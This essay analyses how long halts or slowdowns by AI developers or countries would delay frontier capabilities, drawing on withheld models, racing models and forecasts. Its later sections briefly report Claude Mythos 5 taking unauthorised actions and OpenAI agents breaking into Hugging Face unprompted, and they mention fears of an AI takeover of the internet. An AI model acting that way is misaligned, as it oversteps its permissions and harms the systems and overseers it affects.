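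A halt could change that, because engineers who want to continue the work might leave. They could save a newcomer months of trial and error, but they would bring a close rival little that it did not already know, except about the halted work. A developer that wants to buy time therefore has a reason to keep its staff busy with other work.

A follower can also train its own experts. In *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's five main papers. Nearly all had studied or trained in China, and more than half had never left the country for study or work. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Johnston and Zegart found that 24% had ties to the United States, and 63% of those had spent only a year there.

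A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 researchers. Of the 271 researchers with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

These figures do not show what people learned or whom they talked to. The 80 researchers with an American affiliation were the most cited in the group, so a minority may have brought back much of the skill. But a year at an American university is unlikely to teach anyone how OpenAI runs its training clusters. DeepSeek's engineers probably learned most of what they know about running clusters by training one model after another, much as French and Chinese weapons designers had to learn by doing. Personal contact with the leading project seems to save time, but a well-organised team can catch up without it.

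Epoch AI gives another example. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

### Can AI systems supply the know-how?

A follower can now ask an AI agent for help, and the agent may draw on far more published research than any engineer can. In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system of agents that turns a research paper into working code. To fill in what the paper leaves out, the agents study the code behind related papers and look for practices that similar projects share. They also run their code and fix it when it fails or scores too low. On 40 recent papers, their code's performance differed from the original's by about 10% on average.

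This is much better than the laser builders managed from written sources. But the agents had help that a follower at the frontier would lack. They could read public code for related work and check their own results against those reported in each paper. A company trying to build a capability that nobody has demonstrated has no such results to check against. It also cannot easily repeat a training run that takes months.

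*PRAXIS* (2026) describes a coding agent that lacked knowledge of the unwritten rules of the software it was working on. As a result, it confidently submitted a well-formed program that failed every test. The laser builders knew that their copies didn't work and could phone someone, but an agent that doesn't detect what it is missing has no reason to ask.

*Knowledge Activation* (2026) argues that agents face a similar problem with companies' own software, because much of what makes an engineer effective at working on it is not written down where an agent could look it up. So a follower that rents a good agent gets general engineering skill, but not the leading developer's habits and hard-won lessons.

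Companies are likely to respond by writing down more of this knowledge for their agents. *PRAXIS* proposes having the agent learn the unwritten rules through practice and store them alongside the code they apply to. This would make a company less dependent on a few experts, but a departing employee or a spy could then take a file containing knowledge that used to take years to learn.

An AI agent that has only read about frontier training is much like the people who had all the details of the laser but had never built one. An agent that can run experiments is better placed because it can learn from its own failures, but those experiments require compute. AI may therefore help most where a developer has plenty of chips but too few experienced engineers. It will help less if the leaders keep their best agents to themselves, so a company that halts one capability line but keeps selling its best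 coding agent still helps its rivals catch up.

### Ideas, compute or know-how?

The spread of GPT-3 is a useful test because it involved several kinds of follower. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* concluded that the main obstacle overall was access to compute, followed by expertise, which *Drivers of large language model diffusion* explains as the skill to overcome the difficulties of training large models. Google and DeepMind, however, seem to have been held back because they had not realised how useful such models were, or how predictably they improved with size.

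A rival nearly level with the leader is probably where Google and DeepMind were then. It already has the chips and the staff, so it may lack only evidence that a particular line of capability work is worth the money. As with o1, a halt before the leader has supplied that evidence could delay the rival for much longer than a halt afterwards.

The history of the hydrogen bomb also suggests that experienced rivals need less time for the next step. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb made that move faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie takes this as a sign that tacit knowledge matters more for a country's first nuclear weapon than for later ones.

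Know-how is probably the main constraint on a well-funded late entrant once it has bought its chips. Meta, for example, was six months behind in August 2026. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, Meta's smaller stock of chips explains only one to three of those months. Know-how could account for much of the rest, though Meta may also have used more of its chips for other purposes or made poor choices that better-informed managers would have avoided.

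The leading Chinese developers are also well funded. They have plenty of skilled people but too few chips, so a lack of compute is more likely than a lack of expertise to hold them back.

A small group has to wait mainly for compute. It can read the published methods and rent an agent to help with the engineering, but it cannot pay for the chips. More money for compute could also make up for some missing skill. Rethink Priorities estimated that only the top laboratories could have matched GPT-3 by May 2022 with a compute budget of about $2 million. With $10 million, about four people with suitable experience could have done it.

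But a small group rarely needs to train a frontier model. Once a larger developer releases the weights of an equally capable model, the group can download them and needs only enough chips to run the model. Its wait therefore depends less on its own ideas, compute or know-how than on when the larger developer decides to release the weights.

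## What do rivals do when one AI developer holds back?

AI developers have rarely announced that they were halting work on a capability, so there is little direct evidence of how rivals respond. More often, a developer has finished a model and withheld it. Three such cases are documented well enough to show when rivals responded.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released two larger versions in May and August. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, followed in November, nine months after the announcement.

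Other developers had caught up by August 2019. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet released a model as large as the largest GPT-2. Nvidia had trained a language model more than five times that size.

Later that month, two master's students at Brown University released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had never worked on language models before. They adapted the public code of a similar model called Grover and rebuilt OpenAI's training text by collecting web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, and their model predicted text about as well as the original on most tests. OpenAI's decision therefore kept a model of this size from the public for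 about six months.

The wait might have been shorter if everyone who could release such a model had done so. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Grover's developers and the company Hugging Face held back their own larger models. Few people were making money from language models, so holding back cost them little, as it had cost the biologists little in 1974.

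OpenAI had also made replication easier by publishing a paper and the smaller versions of the model. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that after this, "motivated actors can still replicate results even if we choose not to release". A halt before the announcement would have given the students much less to work from.

Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that the replications had made the exercise moot, while Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI called it "a useful experiment". OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse, so it is hard to say whether the nine-month delay prevented any harm.

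### Claude and ChatGPT in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that the company had feared a release would "kick off an arms race", NDTV reported. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* dates the decision not to release Claude to summer 2022, about three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November.

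The race began even though Anthropic held back its chatbot, and the withheld model may have helped to start it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that in mid-November 2022, rumours of the chatbot prompted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to tell staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One person remembered having two weeks. OpenAI had at one point considered launching its chatbot alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, according to four people cited by Inside Retail. If they are right, the rumours may have brought ChatGPT forward by more than three months.

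If Anthropic had never trained Claude, there would have been no rumour, and OpenAI might have waited until March to release ChatGPT. But a halt by Anthropic would hardly have delayed the underlying capability, because OpenAI could not have shipped ChatGPT in two weeks unless it already had most of what it needed.

Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back bought a few months at a high financial cost. Perrigo thinks it probably lost the company billions of dollars, and Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Amodei calling it "very commercially expensive". Anthropic launched Claude a few months after ChatGPT and then spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected holding back was the right thing to do, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

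### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave only about 40 organisations access, because the model was very good at breaking into computers. Anthropic expected a competitor to take another six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

The first independent match for Mythos Preview came after 23 days. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On 30 April, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded in two of ten. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better at this attack, and GPT-5.5 did better on a range of shorter hacking tasks.

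OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That was too soon for OpenAI to have built the model in response, and hardly anyone outside the organisations Anthropic chose could have studied Mythos Preview. The 16 days are therefore close to the true gap between two developers working independently.

But GPT-5.5 had matched an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. The newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's second simulated attack.

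Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and found that GPT-5.5 was very close to the early version of Mythos. The version that Anthropic's partners received in April was about 7 months ahead of the general trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5.

If OpenAI stayed three months ahead of the trend, it would have matched the partners' version in early August, four months after Anthropic's announcement. This is only an estimate, and the ranges are wide. Another developer had probably matched it by late October, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI found that model comparable to Mythos 5, which is modestly stronger than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's lead in hacking therefore lasted between three weeks and six and a half months, depending on the version and test used.

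Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, stressed that GPT-5.5 was generally available. But Axios reported that OpenAI had put strict safeguards on the public version and offered a less restricted one only to vetted defenders, so OpenAI was also withholding part of what its model could do.

### What can withholding tell us about a halt?

These cases give some idea of how soon a rival reaches the same ability. The Mythos case is the most useful because so few outsiders could use the withheld model. But OpenAI had years of Anthropic's earlier products to learn from, and a long halt would gradually have left it without newer ones.

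Withholding a model generally slows rivals less than a halt would, because the model exists and people usually find out about it. The announcement of GPT-2 showed what was possible, and in 2022 a rumour was enough to do the same. A finished model can also leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through its own servers, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

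In one respect, though, withholding a model might slow rivals more than halting the project would. A developer that withholds one model normally continues its other research, so its staff and chips remain busy. After a halt, rivals may be able to hire the staff and rent the chips.

We also know only about the withheld models that somebody disclosed. If a company quietly abandoned a dangerous line of work and no rival matched it for years, that case would be missing from the evidence.

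### What slows rivals down, and what speeds them up?

Anthropic generally does not publish research on making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. If it halted a project, its rivals would therefore lose few papers. They would mainly lose evidence of which methods work. Even the strongest developers use such evidence. Daily Sabah reports, for example, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved researchers to reasoning models around late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them.

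Rivals may also have less to distil when a leader halts. The leader will probably keep selling its existing models, so a follower that is a year behind can keep distilling them for months. A follower close behind has little left to learn from those models, so the lack of new ones would affect it sooner. If the leader instead withholds a model, rivals can't distil that model at all.

Rivals may also feel less pressure. In late 2025, after models from Google and Anthropic had beaten GPT-5 on several benchmarks, OpenAI told its staff in an internal memo to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to UnHerd. Altman wanted them to delay work on agents, advertising and other projects. Without that competition, OpenAI would have had less reason to postpone other work. But a halt by one competitor would relieve only part of the pressure, because the others would still be releasing models.

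A halt would also help rivals by freeing up customers, engineers and data centres. Business customers can often switch to another company's model within days, and their payments can fund more research there. Engineers take longer to move, and data centres become available only when the halted company gives them up. These shifts would probably be small if the company halted work on a single capability and kept selling everything else.

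Investors might move their money to a competitor, but they might also become nervous about the whole industry. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* notes that AI stocks fell in September 2026 after the heads of the leading American companies called for a slowdown. Investors were reacting to a possible collective slowdown, so the fall is weak evidence about what would happen if one company stopped alone.

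The earlier race between five equal teams shows how much these effects could matter. Each team had a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, so the expected wait for the first success was 0.4 years. Suppose one team drops out, the others absorb a share *a* of its capacity, and everyone then loses a share *s* of their speed because there is less spillover. The expected wait in years is

W = 1 / (0.5 × (4 + a) × (1 − s))

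If the four remaining teams keep their speed and absorb none of the fifth team's capacity, the wait is 0.5 years. If each also loses 30% of its speed, roughly what American biochemists lost in the First World War, the wait is about 0.71 years. If they absorb all of the fifth team's capacity and lose no speed, the wait is 0.4 years, the same as if nobody had stopped.

The table also gives the delay when a leader with a hazard rate of 1.5 stops and the other four teams have rates of 0.25 each.

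| What happens to the other four teams | Delay if one of five equal teams stops | Delay if the leader stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They keep their speed | 1.2 months | 7.2 months |
| They lose 30% of their speed | 3.8 months | 12.3 months |
| They absorb all of the lost capacity | None | None |
| They absorb it all but lose 30% of their speed | 2.1 months | 2.1 months |

Full absorption is unlikely, especially when the leader stops. Smaller teams would have to use the leader's staff and chips as well as the leader did from the first day, and the leader would probably keep some of both. The first two rows are probably closer to what would happen in the first few months. After a year or two, rivals would have had time to hire people and sign contracts for the data centres, but they would also have gone longer without learning anything new from the leader.

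### "Someone else would do it"

The usual case against one company stopping alone is called the replaceability argument. If a competitor would build the same system just as soon and with no more care, the company that stops loses income and influence without making anyone safer.

Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it. He concludes that an indefinite pause is impractical. He may be right, but a temporary halt could still buy time.

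Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry, said Anthropic's old policy meant that if the tools outstripped the company's ability to control them, "they would stop building them". In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It feared that the least careful developers would set the pace, and argued that developers who paused would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

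The second reason goes back at least to 2023, when Anthropic wrote that some of the most serious safety problems might appear only in very capable systems, and that some safety methods work only on large models. A company that stops building such models therefore cannot study them. This is a good argument against stopping for years, but a weak one against halting a single capability line for a few months. In 2022, Anthropic did its safety research on a model it wasn't selling.

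The Mythos case partly supports the first reason, since OpenAI was only weeks behind on AISI's test. But under the policy, Anthropic still promises a delay when it has clear evidence of a significant lead. The same case shows how hard it is to judge a lead, since in April 2026 Anthropic expected its lead in hacking to last at least six months.

"A rival would build it anyway" is also a poor excuse when several companies use it at once. Suppose only two companies are building a dangerous model, and both would finish it on the same day. Neither can prevent it by stopping alone, so the argument excuses both, even though they could prevent it by stopping together.

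The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, divides responsibility by averaging the difference each participant makes over every order in which they could have joined. If either of two companies could build a system alone, the first to join makes all the difference and the second makes none, so each is responsible for half. With five such companies, each is responsible for a fifth. This fits the common intuition that a company is more to blame when it is one of three that could build something than when it is one of hundreds. But the Shapley value doesn't predict what will happen if a company stops, so someone who cares only about results could accept half of the blame and still see no point in stopping alone.

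Holding back may have different results if other developers do the same. Several groups copied OpenAI's staged release in 2019, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies similar to Anthropic's original one on catastrophic risks. But in 2024 Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, warned Perrigo that such promises "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". Anthropic gave up its own promise less than two years later. Companies seem willing to copy restraint when it requires little sacrifice, but there is much less evidence that they will do so when it means losing customers.

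Companies might also stop together. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. Martin thinks they still face a prisoner's dilemma, in which none will slow down without assurance that the others won't take advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, which made slowing down alone even less attractive. Smaller companies might not welcome a joint slowdown. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports that critics fear it would consolidate the largest developers' power just as others were catching up.

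### Why two companies might race to disaster

In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would rather continue even if it knew the other would stop. Two company heads have described their position differently. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote these answers in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why companies that would all like to stop might still carry on.

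In one model, two firms improve their technology at the same steady speed until each stops, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Developing more advanced technology risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm, and it disappears once both have stopped.

Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A firm then compares the percentage gain in profits from slightly more advanced technology with the risk of disaster that comes with it. If another month of work would raise profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of disaster, the firm continues. If the risk is 4%, it prefers to stop, as long as its rival stops too. The rival sees it stop and makes the same calculation, so both stop. They develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist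 would, but no further than a firm would if it judged each step as though its rival's technology would stay where it was.

Slow detection can keep both firms racing. If a firm stops and its rival doesn't notice, the rival pulls ahead and takes some of its profits, while the risk of disaster continues. If the rival is likely to take too long to notice, each firm does better by continuing to race. Fudenberg and Koh show that both firms can then race for ever, which makes disaster certain, although both would have been better off stopping.

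They work out how slow is too slow for a simple case. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, *λ* the yearly hazard rate of disaster and *r* the rate at which firms discount future profits. If *ω* is the yearly rate at which a firm discovers that its rival has stopped, the average detection lag is 1/*ω*. Racing for ever is self-sustaining when *ω* is below

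ω̄ = rα / (λ − α + β)

In the paper's example, *r* is 0.1, *α* is 0.5, *β* is 0.25 and *λ* is 1. If both firms stop at once, each is worth 10 times its current yearly profit. If both race forever, each is worth about 1.2 times that profit. A firm that stops without its rival ever noticing is worth 0.7 times that profit. The threshold is 1/15, so the firms can get stuck in a race if detection takes more than 15 years on average.

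The fifteen-year figure depends on an extreme hazard rate, which gives racing firms a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. Firms then gain so little from racing that stopping is worthwhile even if the response is very slow. If *λ* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.3, the threshold lag falls to about 2.3 years. The formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting how long real companies can wait. Racing is easier to sustain when firms are impatient or gain a lot from each step, and harder when the danger is greater.

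Even with fast detection, each firm would prefer to stop second, so both may go somewhat too far. Shortening the detection lag reduces the expected excess roughly in proportion.

Distrust makes matters worse in a version of Fudenberg and Koh's model where each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. With the numbers in their example, if each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all, the outcome depends on how long detection takes. If it takes three years on average, two willing firms may stop together or may race for ever. If it takes one year, they always race, because each loses little enough by carrying on that it prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. If it takes three months, stopping first becomes worthwhile when the other firm seems likely to hold out, and the chance that two willing firms race for ever is at most about 60%.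 A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore do harm, even when a large one would help.

The model leaves out spillover, the progress a firm makes by learning from its rival. Each firm advances at the same speed whether or not its rival is still working. If the follower had been learning from the leader, it would slow down when the leader stopped, so adding spillover would probably make stopping first less of a disadvantage. The model also has only two firms, and both know exactly how dangerous the technology is. Real developers disagree about that, and one that thinks the danger is small may carry on even after seeing everyone else stop.

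Still, under the model, a developer that halts a project has a strong reason to make the halt visible. A competitor that wasn't told about a training delay of several weeks, like the one Anthropic announced in late 2026, would struggle to distinguish it from an ordinary interval between models. But a company that explains exactly what it has stopped building, and why, may show its rivals which research to pursue. It could instead let outside inspectors confirm that the project's staff and chips have moved to other work, without publishing what the project had found.

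## How much time would halts of different sizes buy now?

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced two measures that slow Anthropic's own work. It had put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour fits human intentions. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety work by January.

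Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. Lotz reports that after training any model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would require every American frontier company to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Neither measure stops Anthropic's other research, and the company had already done something similar that summer. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved Claude Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions. Anthropic still released a record-breaking model in November. That model might have arrived earlier without the pause, but Anthropic kept its lead.

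### How six weeks become three days

The AI Futures Project has simulated how measures like these would change when AI systems reach certain abilities. Lifland gives the median results.

| Measure | Who would follow it | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Anthropic | 2–3 days (for dangerous capabilities in general) | – |
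| 14-day wait for each new model | Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | American frontier companies, by law | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The simulation in *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones, from writing all of a company's software to far surpassing people at almost every mental task. The *takeoff* is the period in which AI takes over AI research and speeds it up. In the simulation, people and AI systems use compute to run experiments, the results lead to better models, and better models speed up the next round of research. A halt slows this loop only if it removes something the loop needs.

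The six-week delay sets Anthropic back very little. At the growth rates in the earlier example of a compute overhang, when the run starts in January Anthropic will have 17% more chips than it had in November and methods that are 30% more efficient, so the delayed model will be better than the one it would have started then.

Anthropic mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. To lose only two or three days out of 42, the company must keep about 93% to 95% of its normal research speed. That seems plausible while each new model is only a slightly better research assistant than the last, though Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay. If Anthropic had stopped all research for six weeks while its chips kept arriving, it would have lost about 26 days by the same overhang arithmetic.

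A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. We can see how the delays add up in a simpler model than Lifland's. Suppose that research speeds up in proportion to the capability of the AI that researchers use, so that capability grows at a steady rate *g*. If researchers always have to use the AI of *L* months ago, the growth rate falls to *s*, where

s = g × e^(−sL)

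A two-week wait stretches a capability doubling that would have taken three months to about 3.3 months, and one that would have taken a month to about 1.3 months. In both cases the wait adds nine or ten days per doubling, so the total delay grows with the number of doublings before a milestone. This may be why the wait delays the automation of white-collar work more than that of AI research. Gould and Bostock, who used the same group's takeoff model, found a 37-day delay to superintelligence, which comes later still.

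Lifland's medians come from wide distributions. The estimates for the 60–90-day wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. The group's forecasts have changed a lot, too. Its December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By summer 2026, its members' median dates for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. The agreement with Gould and Bostock is only weak support because both estimates depend on the same description of how takeoff works.

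The estimates are best read as delays to a developer that follows the rule. If Anthropic waits and OpenAI does not, any milestone OpenAI would have reached first still arrives on the same day. A wait that covers only a company's own research could even help its competitors, who could rent its newly released model and use it for AI research before the company does. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) therefore distinguishes waits that apply only inside the company from waits that also apply to outside users.

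A limit on compute would buy more time. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies spend at most 15% of their compute on making models more capable. In its example of a company today, that share is 64%, so the cap would cut it by about three-quarters. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the fastest part of the takeoff by a year. elifland and romeo slightly prefer a cap to a waiting period because a cap slows progress immediately, but they would ideally combine the two.

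### One company, one country or everyone

The measures so far slow developers without stopping them. The table below estimates how much complete halts would delay the first appearance of a capability anywhere. The ranges are inferences from the lags, races and historical cases described earlier, not published forecasts.

| Who halts | Who would probably get there next | Likely delay | Main uncertainty |
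| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One leading company, on work its rivals are also doing | OpenAI if Anthropic halts, or Anthropic if OpenAI does | 0–4 months | What the rival has not yet released |
| One leading company, on an approach that only it knows to work | Another frontier company, probably American | 6–18 months | Whether rivals already suspect that it works |
| All American companies | A Chinese developer such as Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek | 6–18 months | How much Chinese progress depends on American models |
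| All capable countries | A secret project, or a newcomer outside the agreement | 1–10 years, perhaps longer | Whether every country complies |

When one company halts work that others are also doing, the halt causes no delay if another company was going to finish first anyway. The longest recent interval between OpenAI and Anthropic is four months. The range is larger for an approach that only one company knows to work, but it comes from the earlier guess for OpenAI's o1, which is a single case.

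The range for a halt by all American companies comes from Gan's formula. Chinese developers would need about six months to reach the point where the Americans stopped if they are five months behind and get 30% of their progress from spillover, and about 18 months if they are nine months behind and get 80% from spillover. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the current American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up. That estimate falls in the middle of the range but adds little independent support, because Gan's twelve-month illustration came from the same group.

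A Chinese developer would take longer to reach a capability that the Americans were still three months away from, because it would have to do the remaining work alone. The delay would be shorter if chips and engineers from the halted companies ended up in China.

The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could buy years and potentially decades. The lower end of the range in the table allows for an agreement that breaks down quickly. The upper end is much harder to estimate, because newcomers can enter the field as the compute needed for a given capability falls. A worldwide halt would slow that fall, since frontier developers find many of the new methods, but nobody knows by how much. When such an agreement ends, the unused chips could make the takeoff very fast. The AI Futures Project suggests that each country should be able to destroy the others' compute, to discourage countries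 from leaving.

Adding more companies from one country to a halt delays progress much less than adding the last rival that could continue alone. If Anthropic and OpenAI halted but Google did not, the delay would be about five months, Google's lag in August, plus any delay from the spillover Google lost. A Chinese developer could reach the same point at nearly the same time as Google, so halting the other American companies too would add only a few more months.

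### Spending a lead

A company with a six-month lead over its nearest rival can halt for some of those months to do safety work and still be ahead when it resumes. But a single company's lead is now small. In November 2026, the publicly visible gap between Anthropic and OpenAI was about a week, so neither could halt for a month and count on staying first.

The United States as a whole has a longer lead, and each month of halt may shorten it by less than a month, because its followers gradually lose spillover. The table applies Gan's model to a six-month lead, measured in months of progress at the usual pace.

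| Length of the halt | Lead left with no spillover | Lead left if spillover supplies 30% of the follower's progress | Lead left if it supplies 81% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 5.0 months | 5.0 months | 5.1 months |
| 3 months | 3.0 months | 3.2 months | 3.5 months |
| 6 months | None | 0.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 9 months | None | None | 0.8 months |

The first month of a halt shortens the lead by nearly a full month in every column, because the follower still has plenty to copy. Someone planning a one-month halt can therefore ignore spillover. It matters much more in a long halt, and nobody has the estimate of it needed to plan a nine-month one.

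In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the US has a second, larger budget in its compute advantage. The US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because research can't be split perfectly across more chips, Parrack estimates that the American lab is about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American lab could match the Chinese lab's speed with under a third of its chips and use the rest for safety, security or customers.

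The American lead has stayed roughly steady, though it should have grown if American labs are 1.9 times as fast. One explanation is that spillover from American labs supplies 47% of Chinese progress. In that case, an American lab that slowed to its rival's unaided speed would still lose some of its lead at first, because the Chinese lab would have both its own research and the remaining spillover. Parrack's plan works better if American companies first make their models harder to steal and distil.

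Both Parrack and the AI Futures Project therefore want to use part of the lead to improve security. A lead has little value if a foreign government can steal the leader's weights as soon as the model is ready. A few months spent protecting them could leave the US further ahead than if it hadn't slowed down. Anthropic is using part of its six weeks to secure its weights, which may be worth more than the two or three days of delay.

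Parrack adds that slowing down could delay a project less than it appears to, because haste also causes delays. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Parrack may be right about a modest slowdown, but it's hard to know how many of those setbacks a slower schedule would have prevented.

The time a halt buys also has to be used well. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but is giving only his own views, lists restraint as one of three things that safe development needs, along with progress in making capable systems safe and the ability to judge how risky a system is. A month of restraint mostly delays the same risk if neither of the other two improves.

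### When is a month worth most?

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei explains why he thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so safety researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models provide far more evidence of what can go wrong. Amodei now thinks "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

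The AI Futures Project thinks a month gained late in the takeoff is worth more than a month gained now, because AI systems will then be more dangerous and better at helping with safety research. This counts against a fixed cap on research compute, which gains most of its time while capabilities are fairly low. By contrast, a rule that researchers may use only models at least nine months old has less effect early on and more when progress is fast.

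Waiting for the ideal moment to slow down is risky because companies and governments might not recognise it, or might change their minds before it comes. An early slowdown would give them practice and set a precedent. If security is poor but improving, slowing early could also keep rivals from stealing a stronger model before the improvements are ready. In summer 2026, some members of the AI Futures Project thought that starting an aggressive slowdown at once would be clearly good, while others thought it would be neutral or only slightly good.

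The case for acting early has grown stronger since then. ABC News reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in November. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. At that pace, a one-month halt holds back about as much progress as a two-month halt would have a year before. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) takes the METR result as a sign that superintelligence could arrive by early 2028. He argues that in many scenarios only a pause or an aggressive slowdown within six to 12 months could avert a catastrophe.

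But faster progress also means a lead lasts less time. If rivals move twice as fast too, they can close a given gap in capability in half the time. The US might have the same technical advantage as a year ago but be only half as many months ahead.

### Slow down, pause or prepare

Amodei thinks the danger depends mostly on how developers build AI, and that careful choices can make it very small. He now thinks developers need more time to make those choices, partly because AI research has sped up. He was also swayed by an incident in the summer, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He fears that an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

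Amodei still opposes a full stop, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He also thinks delay harms people, as his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He says Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Another advantage of his plan is that parts of it can begin without a treaty. Anthropic has already let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, and they could check whether it keeps later promises to slow down. The next step would be to set common limits for companies in democratic countries, though some of those limits need government help for legal reasons. The step after that would be to seek an agreement with China.

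A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gave a numerical version of the case against stopping alone. Suppose a company thinks advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well if that company builds it quickly, but a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet. The example clearly illustrates the replaceability argument, but it assumes that the delay would not improve the rival's 60%. Every company could also give itself the higher number.

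The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Lifland argues that researchers will need more than a year or two to learn how to align superintelligence, even with AI systems helping them. If he is right, no halt by one country can last long enough, so it makes sense to use the American lead to get an agreement while that lead lasts.

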